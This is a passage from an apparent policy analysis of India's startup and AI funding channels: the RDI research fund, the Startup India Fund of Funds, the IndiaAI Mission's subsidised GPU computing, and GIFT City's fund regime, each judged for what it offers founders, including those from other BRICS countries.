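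The selection of fund managers is better evidence of delay. The department's timetable allowed 16 weeks for this after the scheme's approval, but a committee of senior officials approved the first large group, 14 venture funds and five research organisations, on 8 October 2026, fifteen months after the cabinet approved the scheme. The managers are expected to raise as much private money as they receive from the research fund, according to webindia123's *RDIF approves 19 fund managers with Rs 7,131 crore commitment* (2026). They still have to sign agreements and choose companies, so much of this money is unlikely to reach founders before 2027.

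The other early manager is the Biotechnology Industry Research Assistance Council (BIRAC). In July the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told Parliament that BIRAC had shortlisted eight projects involving Rs 390 crore, according to IANS (2026). Outlook Business put the expected funding at around Rs 25 crore per startup, or Rs 200 crore for eight. The two totals are consistent if Rs 390 crore is the full cost of the projects and the research fund covers about half. By the end of September BIRAC had not committed money to any startup.

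### The fund of funds for startups

India's fund of funds is much simpler for a startup to understand because the startup never deals with the government. The state-owned Small Industries Development Bank of India (SIDBI) commits the public money to venture funds, which usually buy shares in companies. There is no standard interest rate, and each founder negotiates a price with the venture fund.

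India began the first round of its Startup India Fund of Funds in 2016. The second round, Startup India Fund of Funds 2.0, has Rs 10,000 crore for early-stage startups and for those in science-based technology and innovative manufacturing, according to the cabinet announcement that appears with narendramodi.in's *Text of PM's remarks at BRICS Business Council*. The government wants the fund to attract long-term Indian capital, because venture funds that depend on foreign investors can run short of money when those investors pull back.

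SIDBI continued to make commitments after the summit. On 3 December, VCCircle's *247VC brings SIDBI as anchor investor for maiden fund* (2026) reported that SIDBI had agreed to back 247VC's first fund, which is for very young companies. An anchor investor's early commitment encourages others to invest, which may help managers raising their first fund more than the money itself.

It is much harder to establish how much private money SIDBI attracts. Totals for the first round cannot show this because some investors might have invested anyway, as with the hypothetical BRICS fund. A convincing evaluation would compare the funds SIDBI backed with similar ones it narrowly rejected, as Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee did for companies at Start-Up Chile.

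Venture funds usually call for their investors' money over several years, so a commitment made in 2026 may not reach a startup until 2028. A venture fund's office in Mumbai is also a poor guide to where its companies are. Founders in smaller cities benefit only if a fund manager looks for them, and managers prefer companies they can visit easily.

### Closed applications and conflicts of interest

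On 30 September, less than three weeks after the summit, TDB stopped accepting applications to the research fund, citing "administrative reasons" in its notice. But a source in the science department said in Business Standard's *TDB pauses accepting applications under RDI fund amid capital constraints* (2026) that TDB had more good proposals than money. The science ministry rejected this the next day, according to IANS's *Govt says there is no shortage of funds for RDI scheme* (2026).

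Both sides were partly right. The research fund as a whole had plenty of money, but TDB's allocation was too small for its plans. Pathak had estimated that TDB needed Rs 5,000 crore, but it first received Rs 2,000 crore and later another Rs 1,000 crore. In early September he said it could not sign agreements with a second group of 13 companies until more money arrived. TDB could not draw on the rest of the fund, so that money would not help a founder who missed the deadline.

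Singh had also been unhappy with the pace. In August he told officials to pay the selected companies faster without weakening their checks, according to IANS's *Next round of disbursal to firms under RDI Fund to begin soon* (2026).

Another concern was that the people who choose the companies might have an interest in them. This is hard to avoid entirely, because people who know enough to judge a rocket company have often worked with or invested in one. Singh stressed the need for safeguards to protect taxpayers' money and private capital, according to Business Standard's *Govt stresses conflict-of-interest safeguards under RDI fund framework* (2026).

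Pathak replied that TDB's investment committee needs a supermajority of at least two-thirds. He said that with nine members, a vote of seven to two would pass but six to three would not. Six out of nine is exactly two-thirds, so either the threshold is higher than he said or his example was wrong. A supermajority also helps only a little with conflicts of interest. It makes it harder for one member to push through a friend's company, but easier for three to block a rival's. It matters more that members disclose their interests and leave the room, and in Pathak's example two members did have to stand aside.

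### How much has gone to AI companies

There is no public total for AI companies in either fund. AI is eligible for the research fund, and TDB's list of fields includes regional-language tools for farmers, large language models for Indian languages, AI chips and methods for testing AI safety. The Indian counterpart of the Amharic farming service would fit the list well.

The largest known awards went to companies that don't mainly develop AI. TDB promised Rs 285 crore to The ePlane Company, which is developing electric aircraft, Rs 250 crore to the telecoms equipment maker Tejas Networks, Rs 200 crore to the rocket company Agnikul Cosmos and Rs 151 crore to the drone maker ideaForge. Those four account for 40 per cent of its promises to the first 22 companies, so at most 60 per cent was promised to companies that mainly develop AI. The actual share is probably far lower, since at least three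 of the other companies are in the space industry. Some of these firms use AI in their products, as most technology companies do in 2026. When Business Standard asked about new areas of focus, Pathak mentioned nuclear energy.

The loan terms may be part of the reason. A 15-year loan suits a rocket engine, which can take ten years to develop and then sell for another twenty. An AI model may be obsolete in two years, long before the company has repaid the loan that funded its training. The research fund also excludes "routine" development, which could rule out a startup that builds a useful product on another company's model. Such a startup may get more help from the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that subsidises computing.

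Equity investment suits AI startups better than loans, so the fund of funds is probably the more promising source of money for them. VCCircle's *SIDBI backs Cedar Hill Capital's AI-first fintech fund* (2026) reported that SIDBI committed money in August to a venture fund for financial technology companies built around AI. This is the clearest link between the fund of funds and AI so far, although the venture fund's manager still has to invest the money in startups.

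### Founders from other BRICS countries

The research fund is effectively closed to founders from other BRICS countries. To qualify, a company must be registered in India, have its main operations and global headquarters there, and be controlled by resident Indian citizens. A company that receives funding must also register any resulting patents in India and keep them. Pathak said a company would need the government's permission to sell more than about 20 per cent of itself.

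An Ethiopian founder would not qualify by moving her company to Bengaluru, because she would still control it. She could qualify only as a minority partner in a company that resident Indian citizens control. Even an Indian founder whose parent company is in Singapore or Delaware would first have to move its headquarters to India.

These restrictions follow from the research fund's purpose. The cabinet created it for India's economic security and self-reliance, and the government has good reason to keep technology developed with taxpayers' money, lent at 3 per cent, in the country. The other BRICS governments would probably set similar conditions for their own money, which is another obstacle to a common startup fund.

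The fund of funds lets venture managers choose which startups to back, so a foreign founder with an Indian company could approach them. They would be unlikely to choose a company that exists only in Addis Ababa, because the scheme is meant to develop India's own startup sector. Such a company might instead face an Indian competitor that borrowed at 3 per cent to build a farming assistant and then sold it in Ethiopia.

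## India's subsidised computing for AI developers

The IndiaAI Mission provides computing time rather than the money that India's research and startup funds offer. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion. The largest share subsidises GPUs that startups and researchers rent from private companies. With the subsidy, a startup can rent a powerful chip for about a third of the market price. But the scheme has only a few hundred users, and nine model builders have received most of the subsidy.

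### From a tender to a GPU-hour

The government invites companies to bid to supply the scheme's GPUs, which it does not own. Those that join supply each type of chip at the lowest price offered for it. The first bids averaged Rs 115.85 an hour, 42 per cent below market prices, according to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The government repeats the bidding as new chips appear. Fifteen providers had joined by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

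The state then pays up to 40 per cent of most users' computing bills, whether they are developing a product or running a finished one. It can pay the whole bill for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

An Indian startup offering a counterpart of the Amharic farming service would need official recognition to qualify for IndiaAI's subsidised computing. Recognition is open only to businesses that are incorporated in India, are no more than ten years old and have a turnover of up to Rs 100 crore. The startup would also need experience in AI. The portal also appears to require annual revenue of Rs 50 lakh (about $54,000) or funding of Rs 1 crore, which would exclude two founders with a prototype and no investors.

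The company would then log in with a government digital identity, upload its documents and submit a project proposal with an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours. A committee reviews larger requests submitted by the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. A request filed on 26 March, a day after the deadline, may therefore wait 45 days for an answer instead of 16. Once approved, the company has 30 days to start using the GPUs, and it pays the provider whatever the subsidy does not cover.

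### GPUs, users and budget

| Measure | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mission budget for the year | Rs 1,000 crore | 2026-27 |
| GPUs offered | More than 38,000 | August 2026 |
| GPUs in use | 15,114 | February 2026 |
| Price of one H100, on demand | Rs 153 an hour, or about Rs 92 after a 40 per cent subsidy | October 2026 |
| Approvals | 304 | 8 October 2026 |
| Official wait for large requests | About two to six weeks | Portal rules |

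The H100, made by the US company Nvidia, is the most common chip in the scheme's first round. Press reports often give a subsidised price of about Rs 65 an hour, but that average includes much weaker chips. Prices also vary oddly between configurations. In IndiaAI's *Price Calculator*, a server with eight older A100 chips costs Rs 3,176 an hour, almost three times the Rs 1,087 price of one with eight A100s that have twice the memory.

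The mission has spent slowly. It used only Rs 19 crore in its first financial year, and the government cut its 2025-26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), a page from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. The first year's spending and the budgets for the next two years add up to less than a fifth of the five-year total.

The official figure for computing time is hard to reconcile with the subsidy total. In August the government reported 237 projects with a combined 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists total subsidies on the portal of about Rs 1,326 crore, or some Rs 1,400 for each of those hours, which is nine times the full hourly price of an H100. The government may have counted hours on servers that each hold eight GPUs. If so, the true figure is closer to 75 million GPU-hours, enough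 to run 8,500 GPUs for a year.

### What $1 million buys

The rupee closed at 92.97 to the dollar on 3 December, according to Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026), so $1 million is worth about Rs 9.3 crore. There is no single market price to compare with the subsidised one. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put an H100 at about $2.82 an hour in early 2026. E2E Networks, which also supplies GPUs to the IndiaAI scheme, charges its ordinary customers $3.99, according to its *Simple GPU pricing that scales with your AI ambitions*.

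| Rate for one H100 | Price per hour | GPU-hours for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI, after a 40 per cent subsidy | $0.99 | 1,013,000 |
| IndiaAI, before subsidy | $1.65 | 608,000 |
| SemiAnalysis index | $2.82 | 355,000 |
| E2E Networks' list price | $3.99 | 251,000 |

Relative to the index, nearly two-thirds of the saving comes from the tender and about a third from public money. The low price therefore depends heavily on whether providers are willing to keep supplying chips at that price.

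How far the hours go depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one). If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so:

GPU-hours = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸)

The model sizes and amounts of text below are assumptions.

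| Job | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost with subsidy | Cost at the index price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open model | 8 billion | 1 billion | 33 | $33 | $94 |
| Train a small model | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 12,500 | $12,300 | $35,000 |
| Train a large model | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 583,000 | $576,000 | $1.6 million |
| Train a leading model | 100 billion active | 30 trillion | 12.5 million | $12.3 million | $35 million |

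These costs are for one run in which nothing goes wrong. Failed runs and experiments can easily multiply them, and the salaries of the people who prepare the data are extra. The last row is also a cautious estimate for a leading model. Even so, $1 million is far more than a startup needs to adapt an open model, and enough to train a small one many times over. It would also cover one run of the 70-billion-parameter model at the subsidised rate, but not at the index price. It would cover only about a twelfth of the cost of a run of the leading model.

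Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company building Indian-language models, received 4,096 H100 GPUs in 2025 with a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, according to a repost of the news report *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. At current tender prices, that amount would buy 16 to 20 million GPU-hours, at least 16 times what $1 million buys with the 40 per cent subsidy.

IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), the official guide to choosing chips, recommends a server with eight H100s for training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter run in the table would take more than eight years on one such server. The guide is more useful for smaller jobs, such as adapting a speech recognition model on a single GPU.

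For the farming startup, the cost of answering calls would soon exceed the cost of adapting the model. Running one H100 all year uses 8,760 GPU-hours, which cost about $8,600 with the subsidy and $24,700 at the index price. A request of that size exceeds the limit for automatic approval, so the company would need the committee's approval to keep its service running, though not to build it.

### Shared data and Indian models

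The mission also runs AIKosha, a platform for finding and sharing datasets, which opened with the computing portal in March 2025. It scores datasets and lets developers connect their software to them securely, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions*. Access depends on permissions, so a founder may still need the owner's consent to use a dataset listed there. The government has set up 27 data and AI labs, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

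The government has chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, eight of them for small language models. By August 2026 Sarvam had launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and Gnani.AI had launched a model that answers speech with speech. BharatGen had launched a family of multilingual models, and Avataar AI had launched a video generator. The mission's hackathons and challenges had also led to 20 AI products in public institutions. The number of launches is weak evidence of quality or use.

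Sarvam plans to release a trillion-parameter model by about the end of February 2027, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model would still be smaller than the leading American and Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, argued in the article that India cannot simply copy foreign products because its users speak so many languages and are very sensitive to price.

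In November Sarvam said it would also run open models for customers, including several from China, which prompted complaints that a company with state support was selling foreign technology. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi daily, reported that the government denied any misuse of its support and that Sarvam said its commercial service runs on GPUs it bought with private money. Sarvam has a plausible commercial reason to offer these models, since customers may care more about a chatbot's quality and price than about where its developers live.

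Developers keep the intellectual property in their models, so other Indian startups cannot count on using those models freely. The state may get equity in return for the computing subsidy. In June it was planning to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion.

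### Idle chips and long queues

The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported that in February just over 300 people and organisations were using the portal, and fewer than 40 per cent of its roughly 40,000 GPUs were in use. It suggested that bureaucracy was to blame, because developers had to fill in forms and wait to get the subsidised price. In October a senior official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) instead blamed weak demand: "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

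Two weeks later, founders and investors said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that startups could not get chips soon enough, which is almost the opposite problem. Suppliers had told the payments company Juspay to wait three to six months for GPUs. Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures said young startups often get free cloud credits, so price is not their main difficulty in the first year.

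Both accounts can be true. An established company like Juspay may not qualify as a startup, and a robotics firm that needs a GPU card inside its machine has no use for one in a data centre. Some of the idle GPUs may also not have been installed yet. An older count in Outlook Business listed 34,333 GPUs under contract but only 17,374 installed. If installations had grown little by February, nearly 90 per cent of the working chips were in use.

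The Takshashila Institution proposes replacing the portal with vouchers that startups could spend at any cloud company that meets common technical standards. Startups using them would have to publish the models and datasets they made. Vouchers would shorten the queue, but the publication requirement would deter a company whose model is its only valuable asset.

The government has instead tried to make the scheme safer for providers. In its latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as applications arrive. This protects providers if demand is weak, but it shifts the risk to taxpayers, who will pay for the hours whether or not anyone uses them. The providers may need the help, because import duties can add 25 to 30 per cent to the cost of a high-end GPU, according to the news site Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA B200 pricing cut in India's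 latest AI compute tender round*. This raises doubts about whether they can profit at tender prices.

### Who gets the subsidy

Large model builders received 83 per cent of the Rs 1,275 crore in computing subsidies committed by 8 October, according to an analysis by the news site ThePrint cited in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan. Government departments and state companies received another 12.5 per cent. Researchers and students received 0.8 per cent, and some were awarded only Rs 18, about 20 US cents. That leaves less than 4 per cent, or about $5 million, for everyone else, including ordinary startups.

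Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate national priority. They object that a committee gives a scarce resource to a few companies while independent researchers and smaller firms struggle to get any. They would prefer policies that allow many more experiments, including some that fail.

Some concentration is unavoidable because training a foundation model takes thousands of times more computing than adapting one. India also subsidises up to 100 per cent of the computing bills of foundation-model builders, compared with 40 per cent for other users. The number of small applicants the portal turned away or kept waiting would be a better test of fairness, but there are no public figures for it.

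Physicist and columnist Nishant Sahdev makes a different criticism in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). He argues that the government should spend more on data because computing gets cheaper without its help, whereas nobody else will record India's languages. He is persuasive on data, but GPU rents rose in 2026, contrary to his expectation. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rents had risen 40 per cent. For chips released since 2024, the median advertised price rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), although the mix of chips also changed.

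The mission's budget is also small for what it promises. If all 38,000 GPUs ran all year at the average tender price of Rs 115 an hour, a 40 per cent subsidy would cost about Rs 1,530 crore, roughly one and a half times the mission's entire budget for 2026-27. The government could not afford full use of the scheme unless users paid a larger share. The five-year purchase could cost even more. At the two hourly prices an official gave as examples, Rs 57 and Rs 168, buying every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost between Rs 2,500 crore and Rs 7,400 crore.

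### Imported chips and export rules

The chips in the scheme come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. India designs many chips but relies heavily on imports for manufacturing and advanced packaging, according to IANS's *India poised for big leap in AI, semiconductor manufacturing* (2026). The scheme therefore depends on decisions by the US government as well as India's.

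Some BRICS members depend on those decisions more than others. Under US rules from October 2022 and October 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, but not to India, Brazil or South Africa. A further rule, published in January 2025, would have capped exports to most countries, including India, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The US has since changed its terms for China and the Gulf states more than once, so the 2022 and 2023 rules are a better guide to which members are most exposed than to what a supplier may ship today.

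By June 2026 the US was extending its controls from chips to the most advanced AI models, according to Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026). If a supplier cuts off a closed model, a company with its own computing can run an open one instead, so subsidised GPUs give Indian developers some protection against the model controls, though not against new limits on chips.

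India wants to make more of its own chips. On 31 August it launched Semicon 2.0, a $13.4 billion fund that covers up to half of chip design companies' early costs and 30 per cent of equipment makers' investment. The fund is about twelve times the size of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The government had already approved 12 semiconductor manufacturing projects under an earlier programme, and three had begun commercial production by August. Four days after the BRICS leaders adopted their declaration, Modi met the heads of chip companies and promised them a predictable policy, according to The New Indian Express' *Modi calls on India to become an early leader in emerging technologies* (2026).

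Chips from these factories will not soon replace Nvidia's. In March 2025 the government's press office, PIB, gave a target of three to five years for an Indian GPU, which means 2028 at the earliest. Even then, India would need a domestic factory advanced enough to make it or a foreign manufacturer willing to make it.

### Developers in other countries

India has not publicly offered subsidised GPU time to other BRICS members or to developing countries in general. The voluntary charter from its February summit does not commit it to do so.

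In October officials said they were likely to encourage the scheme's providers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world, which is the closest India has come to offering foreign users access. The providers had asked for this so they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. They would have to charge foreign customers more than the tender price, and sanctions could rule out Russian and Iranian customers.

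The Ethiopian farming company could therefore rent an H100 from E2E Networks at the list price of $3.99 an hour, four times what an Indian competitor would pay with the subsidy. It might get the lower price by setting up an Indian company, because the portal's published conditions for startups include incorporation in India but nothing about the founders' nationality. It would still need the experience in AI, probably the revenue or funding, and someone with an Indian digital identity to log in.

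## GIFT City as a base for funds and founders

India keeps its research loans and subsidised computing for companies in India, but it built GIFT City to handle money from abroad. The district, between Ahmedabad and Gandhinagar in Gujarat, contains India's first international financial services centre (IFSC). A foreign investor can put dollars into a fund there, and the fund can buy shares in an Indian AI startup. By June 2026 investors had promised GIFT City funds more than $45 billion, though little of this appears to be venture capital. There is no public BRICS agreement on the centre.

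### What changes inside the zone

In his 2015 budget speech, India's finance minister, Arun Jaitley, said the centre would become as good as Singapore or Dubai, which he noted were "largely manned by Indians". That March the central bank ruled that businesses in the centre would count as resident outside India under foreign exchange law, according to the centre's regulator, the International Financial Services Centres Authority (IFSCA (2026)). A fund there can therefore hold dollars and send them abroad without India's usual capital controls. When it buys shares in a Bengaluru company, it is legally a foreign investor, even though its office is in India.

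IFSCA began work in 2020. Within the zone, it has the powers that separate banking, securities, insurance and pension regulators hold in the rest of India, so a fund manager mostly deals with one office. VCCircle's *GIFT City funds to report foreign holdings and liabilities to IFSCA* (2026) explains that funds also no longer have to report their foreign assets and liabilities to the central bank.

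The budget for 2026-27 gave businesses in GIFT City's financial centre 20 consecutive tax-free years out of 25, up from 10 out of 15, and a 15 per cent rate after that. The ordinary Indian company rate is roughly 25 per cent, so a fund manager with a profit of $1 million a year would save about $250,000 a year during the tax holiday. But the holiday applies to the manager's business and doesn't exempt the fund's investors from Indian tax when the fund sells shares in an Indian startup at a profit.

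IFSCA's 2025 fund management regulations govern the funds, according to Chambers' *Investment Funds 2026* (2026). They include a category for venture capital schemes, which buy unlisted shares in startups and other young companies. A scheme can have at most 50 investors and must run for at least three years, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2026). It must also be closed-ended, so investors cannot withdraw their money on demand. This suits startup investing because the shares might take years to sell. Investors must normally invest at least $250,000 unless they are accredited, so these funds are for institutions and wealthy people.

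In May 2025 IFSCA added a co-investment framework, which is listed in its *Fund Management*. Co-investment lets a fund's investors put extra money into one of its companies alongside the fund. When a small fund can't provide all the money a startup needs, the startup can raise more this way from investors who already know it.

Founders get less from the centre directly, since its incentives are for financial services. A company that sells fraud-detection AI to banks could apply to set up there, but one whose AI answers farmers' questions would struggle to qualify. Since January 2024, India has also allowed Indian companies to list their shares in foreign currency on GIFT City's exchanges, but this helps only companies large enough to go public. Most founders would deal with GIFT City only through an investor based there, and would not have to move.

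### Promised, raised and invested

| Date | Fund managers | Promised by investors | Raised by funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 202 | $32.1 billion | $17.3 billion |
| March 2026 | 217 | $39.1 billion | $19.5 billion |
| June 2026 | 235 | More than $45 billion | $22.9 billion |

The June figures are from Business Standard's *GIFT-IFSC based funds' commitment crosses $45 billion, shows data* (2026). In March there were 360 fund schemes. Angel One's *GIFT IFSC Closes FY26 with Record Quarterly Surge* reports that funds had raised far less than investors had promised. This is normal for funds that collect money as they find investments. The amount raised had more than doubled from $8 billion in March 2025.

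GIFT City said the funds had invested nearly $17 billion by December 2025, according to IANS's *GIFT City fund ecosystem surges 60-fold to $32 billion, FMEs rise 25-fold*. PMS Bazaar (2026), an Indian investment magazine, puts the total at $15.58 billion, citing the regulator. GIFT City also said that about 85 per cent of the money went to India, which would be roughly $13 billion based on the lower total.

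Very little of the money in GIFT City's funds is identifiable as money for startups. Of the 334 alternative investment funds there in March 2026, 208 were in Category III, which covers funds that, like hedge funds, mainly trade listed securities and can borrow to do so. These funds are of little use to startups, which are not listed on an exchange.

Venture capital schemes in GIFT City were small in September 2024, according to an older breakdown in IFSCA's *Statistics for Fund Management activities in GIFT IFSC*. The 11 schemes had commitments of $191.6 million, of which they had raised $37.3 million and invested $28.7 million. They had invested $19.9 million in India, enough to fund about ten startups at $2 million each. Funds in Categories I and II, which include infrastructure and private equity, had invested $2.8 billion in India by then, more than 140 times as much.

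The venture figure is probably too low, because a manager can also register a venture fund under Category I and the centre has grown quickly since 2024. Even so, the $45 billion total is a very poor guide to how much a founder in Bengaluru could raise.

### From Dubai or São Paulo to Bengaluru

Suppose two individual investors, one in Dubai and one in São Paulo, each put $1 million into a GIFT City venture fund. The fund uses $100,000 from each to buy shares in an AI startup in Bengaluru.

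| Step | Approvals and reports | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager opens the fund | Registers with IFSCA and files the scheme there | None on the manager's profit during the tax holiday |
| 2. The investors send dollars | The fund checks their identity and the source of the money; Brazil requires residents to declare large holdings abroad | None in the UAE; Brazil taxes the purchase of foreign currency |
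| 3. The fund buys the shares | No prior government approval for a software company; the price must be at least fair value, and the startup reports the sale to the central bank | A very small stamp duty |
| 4. The fund sells the shares | The parties report the sale | India taxes the gain |
| 5. The investors receive their money | No Indian approval | None in the UAE; Brazil taxes the gain and credits the Indian tax |

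Five years later the fund sells each investor's $100,000 of shares for $500,000, a gain of $400,000. India generally taxes a venture fund's investors as if they had held the shares themselves. The standard rate on gains from unlisted shares held for more than two years has been 12.5 per cent since July 2024, so each investor owes India $50,000 before surcharges. India's 2026 tax amendments added further reliefs for investors, so the real bill could be lower.

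The investor in Dubai owes nothing more, because the UAE doesn't tax individuals on such gains. Brazil taxes its residents' foreign investment gains at 15 per cent under a 2023 law, which comes to $60,000. After a credit for the Indian tax, the São Paulo investor owes Brazil another $10,000. Both would also pay the manager fees and a share of the profit, which could easily exceed the tax.

GIFT City's dollar accounts let the investors avoid some currency conversions. But the startup earns rupees, so a fall in the rupee would still reduce what the investors get back in dollars.

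The fund could also invest outside India. If it bought shares in the Ethiopian farming company, India would generally not tax the foreign investors' gain. GIFT City could therefore work as a base for investing across BRICS, but at the end of 2025 only about 15 per cent of the money its funds had invested was outside India.

### Singapore and Mauritius

For years many investors bought Indian shares through companies in Mauritius or Singapore because tax treaties usually spared them Indian tax on their gains. India renegotiated both treaties in 2016 and now taxes gains on shares bought since 1 April 2017. In January 2026 India's Supreme Court ruled against the American investment firm Tiger Global, which had claimed treaty protection for its 2018 sale of shares in the online retailer Flipkart through Mauritius companies.

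The two investors in the example would therefore each owe India about $50,000 whether the fund was in GIFT City, Singapore or Mauritius. Neither Singapore nor Mauritius would normally add its own tax, so the choice of location depends on factors other than tax on the gain.

GIFT City is cheaper than Singapore for a fund manager. It charges no company tax for 20 years, while Singapore's ordinary rate is 17 per cent, with lower rates for some fund managers. Staff in GIFT City also cost less, and the startups are closer. But Singapore has much more experienced courts, lawyers and bankers, and investors there can back companies across South-East Asia from the same office. A Brazilian pension fund that has used Singapore for ten years would also need a strong reason to learn a new system.

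Sanjay Kaul, GIFT City's chief executive, accepts that tax relief won't be enough. At a World Bank meeting in Washington in August, he said the centre would have to compete on regulation, legal certainty, technology and talent, according to IANS's *Gujarat CM pitches GIFT City as global gateway at World Bank roundtable* (2026).

### Chinese money

An investor in Shanghai would need Indian government approval under a rule that does not apply to investors in Dubai or São Paulo. In April 2020 India extended this rule to investment from every country with which it shares a land border. The government said it wanted to prevent opportunistic takeovers of Indian companies during the pandemic. Investors from Bangladesh and Pakistan already needed approval, so the change mainly affected China, the only BRICS member or partner that borders India.

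The rule also applies when the investing company is based elsewhere but its real owner is in a bordering country, so investors can't avoid it by going through GIFT City. Before 2020, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were among the largest investors in Indian startups.

India eased the rule in March 2026. An investor from another country can now use the ordinary route if owners in bordering countries hold no more than 10 per cent of it and do not control it, but the investment must be reported. If Chinese investors put $8 million into a $100 million GIFT City fund and had no control over it, the fund could buy shares in the Bengaluru startup without prior approval. If they put in $30 million, the fund would need the government's approval first.

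The government also promised decisions within 60 days for certain manufacturing investments, including electronic components, capital goods and the silicon materials used in solar panels. AI software is not on that list. The easing mostly helps global funds with a few Chinese investors, and factories that need Chinese machinery or expertise. A Shanghai venture fund still needs approval to buy a stake in an Indian AI company.

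The restriction would complicate a pooled BRICS startup fund. If China supplied much of the money, India might have to approve each investment the fund made in an Indian startup. However, India's rules do not treat a multilateral bank or fund as belonging to any one country if India is a member. The NDB meets this condition, so a fund inside the bank could probably take Chinese contributions and still invest in India without that approval.

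### What GIFT City offers AI companies

GIFT City promotes itself to companies that use AI, but it has no public subsidy, licence or fund for companies that develop it. In July Kaul told a conference on global capability centres that the spread of AI made good connectivity, digital infrastructure and supportive regulation more important, and that GIFT City had them, according to IANS's *AI & Ecosystem to Shape India's GCC Growth* (2026). These centres, where multinational companies do their software, finance and research work, could become customers for an AI startup, but they would also compete with it for engineers and can usually pay more.

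In the 2026-27 budget, the government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers worldwide from data centres in India. This is the most relevant tax break for AI, and it isn't tied to GIFT City. It could bring more GPUs to India, and founders in other BRICS countries might rent some of them, but the cloud companies don't have to offer startups a lower price.

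### The summit and the trillion-dollar meeting

In the weeks before the BRICS summit, officials promoted GIFT City as a gateway for international capital in general. Gujarat's chief minister, Bhupendra Patel, did so at the World Bank meeting in August, and in early September the finance ministry issued a statement on the growth of the centre's banks. India Briefing's *BRICS Summit 2026 in India* (2026) linked the centre to the summit most directly, with "GIFT City Opportunities" in its headline. Advisers to foreign companies published it the day after the summit ended. India might well suggest GIFT City as a seat for the startup fund, but the members have not chosen one.

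While the BRICS leaders met in New Delhi, investors gathered at the city's Oberoi hotel for the separate "iBRICS Summit", which got more attention because of the money associated with it. The Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute (SWFI), a private organisation that collects data on state-owned investment funds, organised the investor meeting. It is unrelated to the Innovation BRICS Network, which uses the same short name.

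The $1 trillion in the publicity was the combined assets of the sovereign funds, public pension funds and family offices expected to attend, according to IANS's *Over 500 global investors, leaders to gather for iBRICS Summit* (2026). Nobody had offered to invest that amount. One ten-thousandth of it would be $100 million, the size of the hypothetical BRICS fund described earlier, but most of it was presumably already invested elsewhere.

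The meeting was separate from the leaders' summit, as Outlook Business made clear, but readers could easily have taken it for an official one. The headline of Business Today's *$1 trillion, 500+ investors* (2026) described India as hosting a "landmark BRICS sovereign capital summit". The organisers planned a closed discussion for about 250 people on payments that avoid the dollar and on investment targets. On the second day, they planned to introduce investors to the owners of projects matched to them in advance.

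Participants were also due to sign a "Sovereign Capital Compact" on 12 September. By early December there was no public report that they had signed it or that anyone had committed money. In Webindia123's *India has emerged as net beneficiary of sovereign wealth fund capital* (2026), Michael Maduell, SWFI's chief executive, said on 13 September that India had gained from sovereign funds' investments and that his organisation had seen many joint ventures there, but he named no new investment. Two weeks later the organisers still used the trillion-dollar figure in the headline of SWFI's *Indian Australian Businessman Dushyant Khanna Co-Chairs US$1 Trillion iBRICS Summit* (2026).

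It is too early to call the meeting a failure, because private introductions can lead to deals months later. But it was never likely to do much for small AI companies. The organisers wanted "bankable" projects, mainly in infrastructure, energy and digital capacity, and a data centre would fit that description far better than a startup with no revenue. A Portuguese newspaper article summarised in BISEP's *iBRICS Summit 2026, a business event* questioned why the NDB did not have a central role in the event.

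### How much of the money is new

Some of the money that reaches Indian startups through GIFT City might otherwise have come through Mauritius. India has encouraged this shift by letting foreign funds move to the centre without an immediate tax bill, a concession it extended in 2025 to March 2030. When a fund moves, Gujarat gains jobs and fees, and Indian regulators can supervise the fund more easily, but the move itself gives startups no additional money.

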